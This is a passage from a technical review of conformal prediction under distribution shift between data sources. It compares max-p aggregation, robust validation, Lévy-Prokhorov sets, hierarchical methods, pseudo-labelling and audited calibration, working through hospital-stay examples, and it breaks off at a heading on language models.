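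A result from one source can be misleading, because a concept shift that reduces errors can offset the effect of bad weights. A small effective sample also makes the threshold unstable, so coverage that misses its target by a few points may be due to chance. Success on five known hospitals is weak evidence about a sixth, for the same reasons as in any nested test.

The electrocardiogram collections described earlier probably overlap too little for reweighting to work, because a classifier that can identify the source of 97% of recordings gives most calibration patients a weight near zero. Some of the features it uses, such as recording length, may be unrelated to the diagnosis, so removing them before estimating the weights could keep much of the sample usable.

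### How often do real sources differ only in their inputs?

Researchers have no good estimate of how often data sources share the same relation of answer to input, but the available evidence suggests that an analyst should not assume they do. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) cites earlier research that found concept shift to be common in tabular data. The survey calls this unsurprising because such tables often lack variables that affect the answer. Hospital records typically lack such variables too. Liu and colleagues also think it unlikely that different clinical sites share the same relation. In their heart-surgery data, however, pooling all four regions gave intervals similar to those from the data-driven weights, so any concept shift between regions may have been small.

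Covariate and concept shift are difficult to measure separately. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) offers only approximate measures of them, since the true change in either cannot be determined from a finite sample. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the sources' inputs do not fully overlap, and proposes a new measure that can be estimated from data. Without overlap, the hospitals have no similar patients whose outcomes could be compared, so we cannot tell whether outcomes differ because of the patients or because of how the hospitals treat them.

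## Can prediction sets be built to hold for the worst case?

An analyst can build prediction sets that hold in the worst case, but only over a range of distributions chosen in advance, since no useful method works for every possible target. The range can be the known sources and all mixtures of them. This suits a model used only at the hospitals that supplied its data, when the mix of patients changes or nobody records which hospital a patient comes from. The range can also be every distribution within a stated distance of the data, which may include hospitals that supplied no data.

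### Covering every known source

Yang and Jin cover the known sources with a method they call max-p aggregation:

1. Divide each source's data into a training part and a calibration part, and fix the scores using only the training parts.
2. For a new input and a candidate answer y, compute a p-value for each source k. This is (1 + the number of source k's calibration scores at least as large as y's score) / (1 + nₖ), where nₖ is the number of calibration observations in source k.
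3. Keep the largest of these p-values.
4. Return every answer whose largest p-value is at least α.

A low p-value from one hospital means the answer would fit unusually badly there. The method excludes an answer only if its p-value is low at every hospital, so the final set is the union of the hospitals' separate prediction sets.

The proof takes two steps:

- If the new patient comes from source k, that source's own set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, by the rank argument, and the union contains that set.
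- If the patient comes from a mixture of sources, coverage is a weighted average of the coverage at each source, so it is also at least 1 − α.

The sources do not have to be exchangeable, and there can be as few as two, but each needs enough calibration data. If the target is 90% coverage and one hospital has fewer than nine calibration patients, that hospital's prediction set contains every possible answer, and so does the union of all the hospitals' sets.

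In the earlier example of two known hospitals, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 day at the first and 2 days at the second, and pooled calibration covers only 81% of patients at the second. If both hospitals use the same model, the union is ±3.29 days, which is the second hospital's own interval. It covers 90% of patients there and 99.9% at the first.

The union does not guarantee coverage at new hospitals. In the main hospital example, an interval of ±1.645 days is wide enough for each known hospital, so the union is no wider than the pooled interval, and average coverage at new hospitals is still 75.5%.

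### Learning scores that keep the union small

A plain union can be larger than necessary because each source picks its answers without regard to the others. Suppose that for patients with certain symptoms, four diagnoses have the following probabilities at two hospitals:

| Diagnosis | Hospital A | Hospital B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 168% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 12% |
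| 4 | 3% | 7% | 10% |

For 90% coverage, hospital A would choose diagnoses 1 and 2, and hospital B would choose 1 and 4. The union of these two sets has three diagnoses, but diagnoses 1 and 3 alone cover exactly 90% at both hospitals.

Yang and Jin work out the smallest set of this kind for any input x. Let fₖ(y | x) be the probability, or density, of answer y at source k. The best set contains the answers for which

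**h(x, y) = λ₁(x)·f₁(y | x) + … + λ_K(x)·f_K(y | x) > 1**

and may also need some answers for which h is exactly 1. The weights λₖ(x) are zero or positive, and they maximise (1 − α)(λ₁ + … + λ_K) minus the total amount by which h exceeds 1, summed or integrated over all answers. The slope of this expression with respect to λₖ is the target coverage minus the current coverage at source k. Raising a source's weight therefore helps exactly when its coverage is too low. In the example, a weight of 9 for each hospital gives diagnosis 3 a value of 1.08 and diagnoses 2 and 4 a value of 0.9, so the set contains only 1 and 3.

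In practice, the method estimates the probabilities separately for each source and fits the weights as functions of the input. It then uses −h as the score for every source and runs max-p aggregation on the calibration data. Poor estimates make the sets larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds because the calibration step corrects for them.

The test used three simulated sources with 2,000 observations each and a 90% coverage target. In the linear settings, the learned scores made prediction sets for classification 34% smaller than the plain union, and intervals for numerical answers about 22% narrower. Coverage at the worst source stayed close to 90%.

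The results on real data followed the same pattern. For satellite images from six groups of regions, calibrating on one data-rich region, such as the Americas, gave severe undercoverage elsewhere, while the plain union covered too much. The learned scores gave coverage close to 90% in the worst region, with sets smaller than those of the plain union and smaller even than those calibrated on some single regions. For use of medical services, with white and non-white patients as the two sources, the learned scores gave shorter intervals on average than the plain union, and these could be shorter than intervals calibrated on one group. All of these tests used new observations from known sources, so they did not measure coverage in a new source, such as a seventh region.

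### A given mixture, or every input

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends conformal prediction to this setting under partial exchangeability, a weaker condition than exchangeability. The guarantee holds for a given mixture of hospitals, not for each hospital separately.

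A simple case shows why a known mixture makes the problem easier. Suppose K hospitals have N calibration patients in total, with nₖ at hospital k, and the new patient comes from hospital k with probability (nₖ + 1)/(N + K). Then the ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)⌉-th smallest calibration score is a valid threshold. To see why, imagine one extra patient at every hospital, and let the cutoff be the score of the same rank among all N + K patients. A new patient at hospital k is as likely as any other patient there to score at or below the cutoff. Averaging this probability over the hospitals, weighted by the given probabilities, gives the expected share of all N + K scores at or below the cutoff, which is at least 1 − α. Removing the K imaginary scores cannot lower the threshold.

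This threshold is close to the pooled calibration threshold, about ±2.6 days in the example with two hospitals. If the assumed mixture weights the hospitals equally but 90% of new patients come from the second, coverage is only about 82%, whereas the union keeps it at 90% or more. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) instead aims to give each participant a valid set. It notes that some federated methods assume all participants have similar data, and that their coverage is badly wrong under covariate shift.

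Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, pursue the more ambitious goal of correct coverage at every input after a shift. They train a normalizing flow, a neural network whose transformation can be reversed, to turn the test distribution into the calibration distribution. One branch transforms the input and the other transforms the answer. For a new patient, the method transforms the input, builds a prediction set as if the patient came from the calibration data, and then reverses the transformation for the answers in that set.

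Coverage is correct at every input if the transformed test data match the calibration data exactly and the original sets have correct coverage at every input. Neither condition is guaranteed in finite samples. Training also compares inputs and answers together, so it needs answers from the test distribution or from sources that can stand in for it.

Xu and colleagues bound the average loss of coverage over inputs by √(2κL)·(ηW + ¼). W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and κ, L and η are constants that depend on the score and the data. The ¼ makes the bound weak. For absolute errors with N(0, 1) noise, the bound allows a loss of about 32 percentage points even when W is zero and no coverage is lost. Experiments on nine datasets, in which the method improved coverage at individual inputs, support it better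 than the bound does.

### Robust validation

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) protects against every distribution within a distance ρ of the calibration data, where the analyst chooses ρ. The distance is an f-divergence, which averages a function of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. One common choice is the χ²-divergence, the average of (ratio − 1)² over the old distribution. The method raises the threshold until the prediction sets cover at least 1 − α of observations under every distribution within that distance.

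Only the scores matter for this calculation. If the joint distribution of inputs and answers moves by at most ρ, so does the distribution of the scores. The worst case then follows from a comparison of two probabilities:

- Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the old scores and a share z of the new ones.
- The smallest χ²-divergence that can produce this change is (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)). It occurs when all scores below the threshold become less common by the same factor, and all scores above it become more common by the same factor.
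- If the divergence is at most ρ, coverage is therefore at least **β − √(ρβ(1 − β))**.
- The analyst picks the β for which this equals 1 − α, and uses the β quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold.

Cauchois and colleagues print 2ρ instead of ρ under the root, which is correct if the divergence includes a factor of ½.

For a 90% target and a radius of ρ = 0.01, the level β is 92.6%. With N(0, 1) noise, this widens the interval from ±1.645 to ±1.79 days. If the actual divergence is 0.05, coverage is still at least 87%, so a radius that is a bit too small lowers coverage only a little. β has to be slightly higher when the calibration set is finite.

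In the hospital example, a new hospital with offset μ has a divergence of cosh(μ²) − 1 from the familiar hospitals, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The table shows the smallest radius that includes each hospital.

| Offset, in days | Radius needed | Level β | Robust interval | Narrowest interval with 90% coverage there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | ±1.645 | ±1.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 94.2% | ±1.89 | ±1.84 |
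| 1 | 0.54 | 98.6% | ±2.46 | ±2.28 |
| 2 | 26.3 | 99.96% | ±3.56 | ±3.28 |

The extra width is modest, but the radius is hard to interpret. The radius grows from 0.54 to 26.3 when the offset doubles from 1 day to 2. Also, at a level of 99.96%, the threshold is finite only with at least 2,650 calibration patients.

The interval's width also depends on the choice of distance. With total variation distance, the worst-case level is 1 − α + ρ, so the interval becomes infinite once ρ exceeds α. A hospital with an offset of 1 day is at a total variation distance of 0.21 from the familiar ones. A set that includes this hospital would therefore give infinite intervals at a 90% target, even though ±2.28 days would be enough to reach that target there.

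### Letting scores move

An f-divergence such as χ² only allows the new source to change how common the old scores are. If no familiar hospital could produce an error above 5 days, a hospital with some errors of 6 days would be infinitely far away. Wasserstein distances avoid this problem by measuring how far scores move.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine both ideas. Every score can move by up to a distance r, and a share ρ of the scores can move anywhere. The worst-case threshold is then

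**the (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the calibration scores, plus r**

This is because moving every score up by r raises every quantile by r. Moving a further share ρ of the scores above the threshold reduces coverage by ρ, and the higher quantile makes up for this. The rule protects against total variation shifts when r is zero, and against shifts in ∞-Wasserstein distance, the farthest that any score has to move, when ρ is zero.

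Suppose r is half a day and ρ is 3%. The 93% quantile of the familiar errors is 1.81 days, so the interval is ±2.31 days. Because r is in days, it is easier to discuss with a doctor than a χ² radius. If a hospital has an offset of 2 days, an absolute error there can change by at most 2 days, so setting r = 2 and ρ = 0 gives a wide enough interval for its patients, ±3.65 days. The narrowest sufficient interval is ±3.28 days.

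A later paper, *When Environments Shift* (2026), uses the same family of shifts to plan actions safely in environments that differ from the training data.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits and photographs, adding noise to the images and changing some of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage as the shift grew, while the robust sets stayed valid. Here the researchers knew how much noise they had added, but still had to decide how strongly it could affect the scores. The limit they could estimate from data was too loose, so they used a smaller value that worked in their tests.

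### A distance from the nearest mixture

*Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) presents a method that protects against every distribution within a divergence ρ of at least one mixture of the known sources. For each possible threshold, the method computes the share of scores below it at every source and keeps the lowest share. The final threshold is where this lowest share reaches the raised level β.

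If ρ is zero, this threshold is the largest that any single source needs. With one shared score, it gives the same set as Yang and Jin's union, apart from finite-sample corrections. For the two hospitals with noise of 1 and 2 days, the interval is ±3.29 days. A χ² radius of 0.05 raises the level from 90% to 94.9% and widens the interval to ±3.91 days.

Zou and Liu advise against drawing a ball around the pooled data, because it can exclude a hospital that supplied some of the data. When sources do not overlap, a source that supplies a fifth of the pool is at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log 5, or about 1.6, from the pool, so a ball with a smaller radius excludes it. Measuring from the nearest mixture of the sources includes every known source even when ρ is zero.

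However, their finite-sample correction can raise the level substantially, because it requires all the estimated shares to be accurate at every threshold at once. With five sources of 200 patients each and a 90% target, the corrected level is above 100% even if ρ is zero, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. With 1,000 patients per source, the level is 96.6%. Max-p aggregation covers the same mixtures without this correction because it uses the rank argument within each source.

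Zou and Liu changed the noise at the target in simulations with one and two sources. Ordinary split conformal prediction missed its intended coverage, and their method met it. They ran no tests on real datasets because they did not know how to set ρ for them. They compare this limitation to research on adversarial attacks, where a guarantee also applies only if the attack is no larger than an assumed limit.

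### How to choose the radius

Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius by looking for groups of calibration observations with poor coverage. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. Each direction is a weighted combination of the inputs, such as age and blood pressure.
2. Along each direction, consider every group of patients whose combined value falls within some range and who make up at least a chosen share of the data, such as a third.
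3. Find the lowest threshold for which, in most directions, even the worst group has at least 90% coverage.
4. Convert this threshold into the corresponding radius.

A faster version uses regression to find one direction in which errors tend to grow. Both versions assume the future shift will be no worse than the differences between groups in the current data.

They tested this on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. Other researchers had built the new sets by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets covered more images with every method they tried for choosing the radius, and were not much larger.

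A radius chosen this way can still be far too small for a new hospital. In the hospital example, the model's errors have the same distribution in every group of calibration patients, so the search would find poorly covered groups only by chance. The resulting radius would be near zero and would barely improve coverage at new hospitals.

Differences between held-out sources provide a better basis. An analyst can proceed as follows:

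1. Train the model on some of the sources, and choose a fixed reference distribution of scores, for example from other patients at those sources.
2. For each of the K remaining sources, measure the distance between its score distribution and the reference.
3. Use the ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉-th smallest distance as the radius.

If the new source is exchangeable with the K held-out ones, the rank argument shows that its distance is at most this radius with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, the intervals cover at least 90% of the new source's patients in expectation. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that a radius of this kind cannot be smaller in general. For the set to contain the true distribution with a given probability, whatever features the analyst observes, its radius must be at least the quantile, at that probability, of the true distribution's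 distance from the centre given those features.

This choice relies on the same assumption as leave-one-source-out calibration and needs as many sources. If the new hospital comes from a different population, the distances between the known hospitals do not limit how far it can be from them.

The distances are also hard to estimate. Two samples of continuous scores usually have no values in common, so the total variation distance between the raw samples is 1 even if both come from the same distribution. An analyst has to group or smooth the scores first, and the radius depends on how this is done. Leaving out one source at a time would save data, but the reference distribution and the model would change from one source to the next, so the simple rank argument would no longer apply.

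Another shortcut is to derive a starting value for a Wasserstein radius from a conformal threshold. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests using the conformal threshold minus the ordinary sample quantile. According to the paper, this is not a certified radius, because the conformal threshold controls one quantile and does not show that the whole distribution is within that distance.

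### What the protection costs

Setting the radius from held-out sources cannot give narrower intervals than setting the threshold from them directly. If the radius is the k-th smallest distance, at least k sources lie within it, and each requires a threshold no larger than the worst-case threshold. The k-th smallest required threshold is therefore also no larger than the worst-case threshold. Duchi and colleagues use this k-th smallest threshold in their multi-environment split method, so apart from finite-sample corrections, its interval is never wider than the worst-case interval.

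The table compares the methods in the main hospital example, which has many hospitals, many patients at each, and δ = 0.1. It assumes that the final model performs like the leave-one-source-out models at new hospitals.

| Method | Interval, in days | Average coverage at new hospitals | New hospitals with at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of known hospitals, one shared model | ±1.645 | 75.5% | 0% |
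| Usual leave-one-source-out calibration | ±2.33 | 90% | 70% |
| Multi-environment split | ±2.93 | 96% | 90% |
| χ² distance, radius from held-out hospitals | ±3.18 | 98% | 94% |
| ∞-Wasserstein distance, radius equal to the 90th percentile of offset sizes | ±3.29 | 98% | 96% |
| Total variation distance, radius from held-out hospitals | Infinite | 100% | 100% |

Most of the increase in width over leave-one-source-out calibration comes from requiring adequate coverage at 90% of hospitals instead of on average. The χ² and ∞-Wasserstein intervals are another 9% and 12% wider than the multi-environment split interval, but they protect against other distributions within the radius, including some that no known hospital resembles. The extra width is justified only if the analyst has a reason to expect such shifts and can say how large they might be.

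Published results on real data do not establish which method gives smaller sets. Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, where sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of 182 possible labels. But they chose r and ρ by measuring coverage on the test cameras, which requires labelled photographs from cameras that are supposed to be new. The wildlife tests by Duchi and colleagues had far fewer possible labels and no radius to choose, so the set sizes are not directly comparable.

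## What can a few labelled examples, or only unlabelled ones, from the new source add?

A few labelled examples from the new source can make intervals much narrower and correct most of the undercoverage at an unusual source. Unlabelled examples help only under assumptions about the shift that cannot be confirmed from those examples.

The main hospital example, in which offsets and patient noise each follow N(0, 1), shows how much labels can be worth. Suppose the new hospital reports the actual stays of k randomly chosen patients. The analyst averages the model's errors on them (actual stay minus predicted stay) and adds k/(k + 1) of this average to every later prediction. The remaining error has a variance of 1 + 1/(k + 1), which gives the following intervals at a 90% target, where k = 0 is the leave-one-source-out interval:

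| Labelled patients, k | Interval, in days | Coverage at a hospital with an offset of 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.33 | 63% |
| 1 | ±2.01 | 81% |
| 5 | ±1.78 | 89% |
| 10 | ±1.72 | 90% |
| 20 | ±1.68 | 90% |

Knowing the offset exactly would give ±1.645 days, so data from five patients removes about four fifths of the extra width. The calculation assumes the analyst already knows from many other hospitals how much offsets vary. Methods with a proven guarantee have to work without that knowledge.

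### Rescaling by the size of each source's errors

One outlying source can set the width of every interval, as in the dopamine and wildlife experiments described earlier. To prevent this, Duchi and colleagues adapt their multi-environment split method to measure each source's errors relative to that source's own scale. Suppose the new source has L labelled observations, chosen at random. After training the model f as before, the analyst takes three steps:

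1. In each calibration source, draw L observations at random and take a high quantile of their errors as the source's scale.
2. Divide the source's other errors by this scale and take their 1 − α quantile. Then set q from these rescaled quantiles as in the original method.
3. Compute the new source's scale s from its L labelled observations in the same way, and return the interval from f(x) − s·q to f(x) + s·q.

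In the earlier example of nine calibration hospitals, the error quantiles ranged from 3.1 to 7.5 days, and with δ = 0.1 the margin was 7.5 days for every new hospital. The hospital with the 7.5-day quantile probably has a large scale too, so its rescaled quantile may be close to the others. If the largest rescaled quantile is 1.1 and the new hospital's scale is 4 days, the margin there is 4.4 days.

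The method keeps its (α, δ)-coverage because it measures every source's scale from the same number of randomly chosen observations, none of which influence the model. The rescaled quantiles of the calibration sources and the new source are therefore exchangeable, so the rank argument applies to them as it did to the original quantiles. The guarantee covers the new source's remaining observations and holds even if the scales are inaccurate. It would fail if the analyst used thousands of observations to measure the known sources' scales and only 30 for the new one, because the known scales would then be more precise.

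Duchi and colleagues used the 95% quantile of the labelled errors as the scale, with 30 labelled readings per electrode and 20 labelled photographs per camera. With the usual rounding, this quantile is the largest error at both sample sizes, and it is infinite with fewer than 19 labels. In both datasets, rescaling reduced the average size of the prediction sets and kept the promised coverage. For the electrodes, it helped at moderate values of 1 − α but made little difference when 1 − α was close to 1. They also rescaled hierarchical conformal prediction and got smaller sets, but there they assumed that the test source's scale was known exactly, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

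Rescaling widens the margin when sources are alike. Suppose the errors at every hospital follow N(0, 1), there are many hospitals with many patients each, and δ is 0.1. The unscaled margin is 1.645 days. With scales from 20 labelled patients, the typical margin is about 2.17 days, a third wider, because the largest of 20 errors varies a lot by chance. If the analyst knows relevant features of each source, such as hospital size, Duchi and colleagues suggest estimating the scale from those instead, which requires no labels.

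Rescaling also does not move the centre of the interval. At a hospital with an offset of 2 days, an interval centred on the original prediction needs a margin of at least 3.28 days to reach 90% coverage. Correcting the prediction itself, as in the first table, achieves the same coverage with about half that margin.

### Generalized hierarchical conformal prediction

Mallick and colleagues use the new source's labels both to correct predictions and to set the threshold. As described earlier, a few early answers break the symmetry between sources, because the new source's size is not determined in the same way as the others'. The method, generalized hierarchical conformal prediction, repairs this by giving the new source the size of a randomly chosen known source. With o labelled observations from the new source, the version used in the experiments works as follows:

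1. Consider the known sources with more than o observations. Select those closest to o in size, up to half of all known sources, and train a shared model on the rest.
2. Draw one selected source at random as the donor. Assign its size to the new source, and remove the donor's data from calibration.
3. In the new source and each remaining selected source, average the answers of the first o/2 observations, rounded down. Mix this local average with the shared model's prediction.
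4. Compute the scores of the other observations, and give every source the same total weight, including the new one. The new source's share is divided among all the observations it would have at the donated size, and those not yet seen count as infinite scores.
5. Use the weighted 1 − α quantile as the threshold.

The donation works if a source's size is independent of its distribution. The new source with a donated size can then be treated like any other selected source, and removing the donor avoids counting the same size twice. Coverage of the next observation is at least 1 − α. If the new source's full size is known, as with a school class whose enrolment has closed, the analyst can use that size and needs no donor.

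Labels from the new source reduce the weight at infinity, the weight that makes ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction so conservative with few sources. Suppose there are ten selected sources with 21 observations each, and 20 labels from the new source. Ten of these labels go into the local average. Only one of the other 11 observations is unseen, so infinity gets 1/11 of the new source's 10% weight, or 0.9%. Ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction with ten calibration sources would put 9.1% there. But if the donated size were 1,000 instead of 21, about 99% of the new source's weight would still be at infinity, and the 20 labels would help mainly through the local average.

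The table gives results at a 90% target for a simulation and for real data. The simulation had 20 known sources with 21 observations each. The real data are the American Community Survey incomes of recent immigrants in California, described earlier.

| Labels from the new source | Simulation: average width | Simulation: coverage | Incomes: average width | Incomes: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
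| Ordinary hierarchical method, no labels | 33.5 | 92.6% | $531,277 | 98.3% |
| 0 | 34.2 | 92.4% | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 27.5 | 92.5% | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 21.2 | 91.8% | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 15 | 17.5 | 91.0% | $200,557 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 13.6 | 89.3% | $174,906 | 93.8% |

The 89.3% has a standard error of 1 point, so it is compatible with the guarantee. Most of the gain in the simulation came from the local averages. Without them, 20 labels reduced the width only to 26.7. At a 95% target, where the ordinary method's intervals were all infinite, the new method gave finite ones with 14 or more labels.

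In the survey, the number of immigrants in an area may be related to their incomes, so the assumption about size is only approximately true. Coverage still stayed above 90%. One drawback is that two analysts with the same data can get different intervals because they draw different donors. Mallick and colleagues also give a version that averages over donors, but its proof requires the 1 − α/2 quantile, which makes the intervals wider.

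### Calibrating on the new source alone

An analyst with at least nine labelled examples from the new source can run split conformal prediction on them and ignore the other sources when setting the threshold. Nine is the minimum for a finite interval at a 90% target.

This method's coverage is an average over patients at that one hospital, so it holds even if the hospital is unlike any other. Rescaling and generalized hierarchical conformal prediction, by contrast, both require the new source to be exchangeable with the known ones. In the main hospital example, the typical threshold from nine patients is about 1.8 days at a hospital with an offset of 0 and 3.4 days at one with an offset of 2.

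The disadvantage is that nine labels give an unstable threshold, with a 13% chance that the resulting intervals cover less than 80% of later patients at the hospital. Borrowing data from other sources makes the interval width steadier. In the income data, Mallick and colleagues compared their generalized method with one that used half of an area's labels to train a local model and the other half to calibrate it. The local method gave infinite intervals with 15 labels or fewer. With 20, its intervals averaged $211,223 wide, against $174,906 for the generalized method, and the standard error of the average was four times as large. An analyst who already has a model trained on other areas could use every label for calibration, so nine could be enough.

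All three approaches assume that the labelled observations are representative of those to come. This assumption can easily fail for hospital stays. If a hospital starts using the model on Monday and sends its first 20 outcomes on Friday, all of them will come from patients who went home within the week. The correction would then shorten the predictions for everyone, including patients who will stay a month.

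### Calibrating on the model's own guesses

Reweighting needs no labels from the new source, but it cannot correct concept shift. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta study a different case, in which each class is as common as before but looks different, as when a new camera changes the appearance of every animal. The analyst runs the classifier on the new inputs, treats its predictions as the true labels, and calibrates on them in the usual way.

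The score depends on the margin, which is the classifier's raw output for an answer minus its highest output for any other answer. The score is minus the margin. Siahkali and colleagues prove that

**coverage ≥ 1 − α − R − Lρ**

- R is the average ramp loss on the old source. This loss is 1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if the true answer has a margin of at least 1, and between 0 and 1 if the classifier is right by a smaller margin.
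- L limits how quickly the margin can change as the input changes.
- ρ is the average distance that the inputs of each class have moved, measured by the Wasserstein distance and weighted by how common the class is.

Calibration ensures that the set contains the guessed answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the set contains the guess but misses the true answer, the guess is wrong, so coverage is at least 1 − α minus the error rate on the new source. That error rate is at most the ramp loss there, which is at most the old ramp loss plus Lρ. With a 90% target, an old ramp loss of 8% and a shift term Lρ of 5%, guaranteed coverage is 77%. The analyst has to assume a value for ρ, because unlabelled images do not show how far each class has moved.

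Wrong guesses make the threshold too low. The classifier always guesses the answer with the lowest score, so a guess never scores higher than the true answer. Ties aside, every guess has a negative score and every other answer a positive one. A finite threshold therefore gives sets with one answer or none, and coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. At an 80% target, the sets contain about 0.8 answers on average however severe the shift, so the user gets no warning from their size when the classifier gets worse.

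Siahkali and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier's guess with a random answer whenever the guess was too uncertain, which raises the threshold. They chose the cut-off for uncertainty using labelled data from the old source. The table shows coverage at an 80% target, with the average set size in brackets, for the strongest shift reported in each of three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other two contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

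| Calibration data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from the old source | 24% (0.4) | 30% (0.8) | 56% (5.0) |
| New images with guessed labels | 33% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 26% (0.8) |
| Guesses, with random labels where unsure | 53% (2.3) | 78% (4.8) | 86% (24.6) |
| New images with true labels | 80% (5.5) | 80% (5.1) | 80% (17.1) |

Plain guesses did worse than the old labels on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was least accurate. Random labels never give lower coverage than plain guesses, but they are not guaranteed to raise it by the right amount. They raised it too little on the digits. On CIFAR-100 under a mild shift, they gave 93% coverage with 15.2 answers per set, when 5.8 would have been enough for 80%.

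### What is impossible without labels

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* examines coverage within each class, for example among patients with a particular disease. It shows that when nothing limits the shift, unlabelled data cannot guarantee this coverage for every possible target without making the prediction sets needlessly large for some targets. Coverage alone requires no labels, because a set that lists every answer always has it.

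Suppose 10% of patients at a new hospital have an unfamiliar pattern on their scans, and another 5% have familiar scans and a certain disease. The scans would be the same whether all or none of the patients with the unfamiliar pattern had the disease, so a method without labels from this hospital would return the same prediction sets in either case.

In the second world, 15% of all patients have the disease, so with 90% coverage the method can miss at most 1.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses fall on people with the unfamiliar pattern, the sets must include the disease for at least 85% of that group. In the first world, all of those inclusions are unnecessary, and they add at least 0.085 answers to the average set. More unlabelled scans would not reduce this.

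The result does not apply if the analyst can justify an assumption that links the sources, such as covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far each class moves, so it is consistent with the bound of Siahkali and colleagues. Old labels can also be enough in a particular case. In one test from the same paper, a classifier of household objects moved from clip art to photographs. With a single threshold set on clip art, coverage was 98% overall but only 19% for the worst class. Separate thresholds for each class, also set on clip art, raised the worst class's coverage to 86%. But when a model that recognises human actions moved to recordings from a different sensor, both approaches gave about 50% coverage overall and almost none for the worst class. An analyst could not have told from the old thresholds which outcome to expect.

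### How many labels each class needs

The same paper works out how many labels are enough to set a threshold for each of K classes so that, with a fixed level of confidence, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + ε in all classes at once. If every class gets the same number of labels, the number needed per class grows in proportion to (log K)/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels. In the worst case, no method that fixes the number of labels for each class in advance and uses one threshold per class can improve on this rate.

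Finite thresholds alone require fewer labels. Nine per class are enough for 90% coverage on average. To be 95% confident that a particular set of thresholds covers at least 90% of every class, the method in the paper needs

**m ≥ log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α)**

labels per class, with δ = 0.05. For "survives" and "dies", this is 42 each. If one patient in ten dies, the hospital would need the outcomes of about 420 patients to observe 42 deaths. For 60 classes, it is 74 each, or 4,440 in total.

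A test on recordings of 60 human actions, performed by people who were not in the training data, suggests that a few new labels can be worse for calibration than many old ones. Separate thresholds from the old source gave average coverage of 79.3% in the weakest tenth of classes. Thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave 75.7%, with larger prediction sets, and it took about 42 labels per class to match the old thresholds. Prediction sets with the stricter guarantee were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large with 149.

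### Auditing an existing model

An analyst with a few hundred labels can also use some of them to learn where the model fails. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues propose this in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026). They assume nothing about how the new source differs from the old one, but they need labelled observations that are exchangeable with the future ones. The method has four steps:

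1. Divide the labelled observations from the new source into two parts.
2. In the first part, record whether each of the existing model's predictions was right. Train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the input and from signals such as the existing model's confidence.
3. Use the audit model either to adjust the existing model's probabilities or to divide inputs into more and less reliable groups.
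4. Calibrate on the second part, either for all inputs together or so that coverage holds within each group.

Suppose the existing model gives a patient a 93% probability of surviving, but the audit model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right. The first version of step 3 then uses probabilities of 70% for "survives" and 30% for "dies". Predicting whether a model is right is often easier than retraining it, especially if its errors occur mostly in a recognisable kind of case.

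The new labels ensure 90% coverage on average even without an audit. The audit is meant to spread that coverage more evenly. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 200 to 5,000 labels on simulated five-class data, where 10% of new observations had random labels. All methods had 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on the observations with random labels. The audited versions came much closer to 90% on these observations while keeping the average set small. Retraining the whole model on the new labels also improved coverage for them but gave larger sets. Until many labels were available, the retrained model's sets were about as large for easy observations as for hard ones.

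Results were similar for tissue images from CAMELYON17 with 200 to 2,000 labels. But 90% of the target images in that test came from the hospital that had supplied the training data, and 10% came from a second hospital. This is a milder change than moving the model to a new hospital, and is more like a laboratory starting to receive some slides from elsewhere.

Even coverage is guaranteed only if the audit model is accurate. If it puts a share e of patients in the wrong group, coverage in a group that contains a share g of patients can fall short by up to (1 + α)e/g. With a 90% target, misplacing 2% of patients could leave coverage up to 22 percentage points short in a group that contains 10% of patients. Zhou and colleagues name very small label budgets as the main limitation, because the audit model and the calibration step have to share the labels.

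## Do the same problems arise for language models and for calibrated probabilities?

Language models and calibrated probabilities have the same problems. A threshold set on one collection of questions often fails on another, and a correction that makes a model's probabilities accurate on several sources together can leave them inaccurate on a new source.

### Multiple-choice questions

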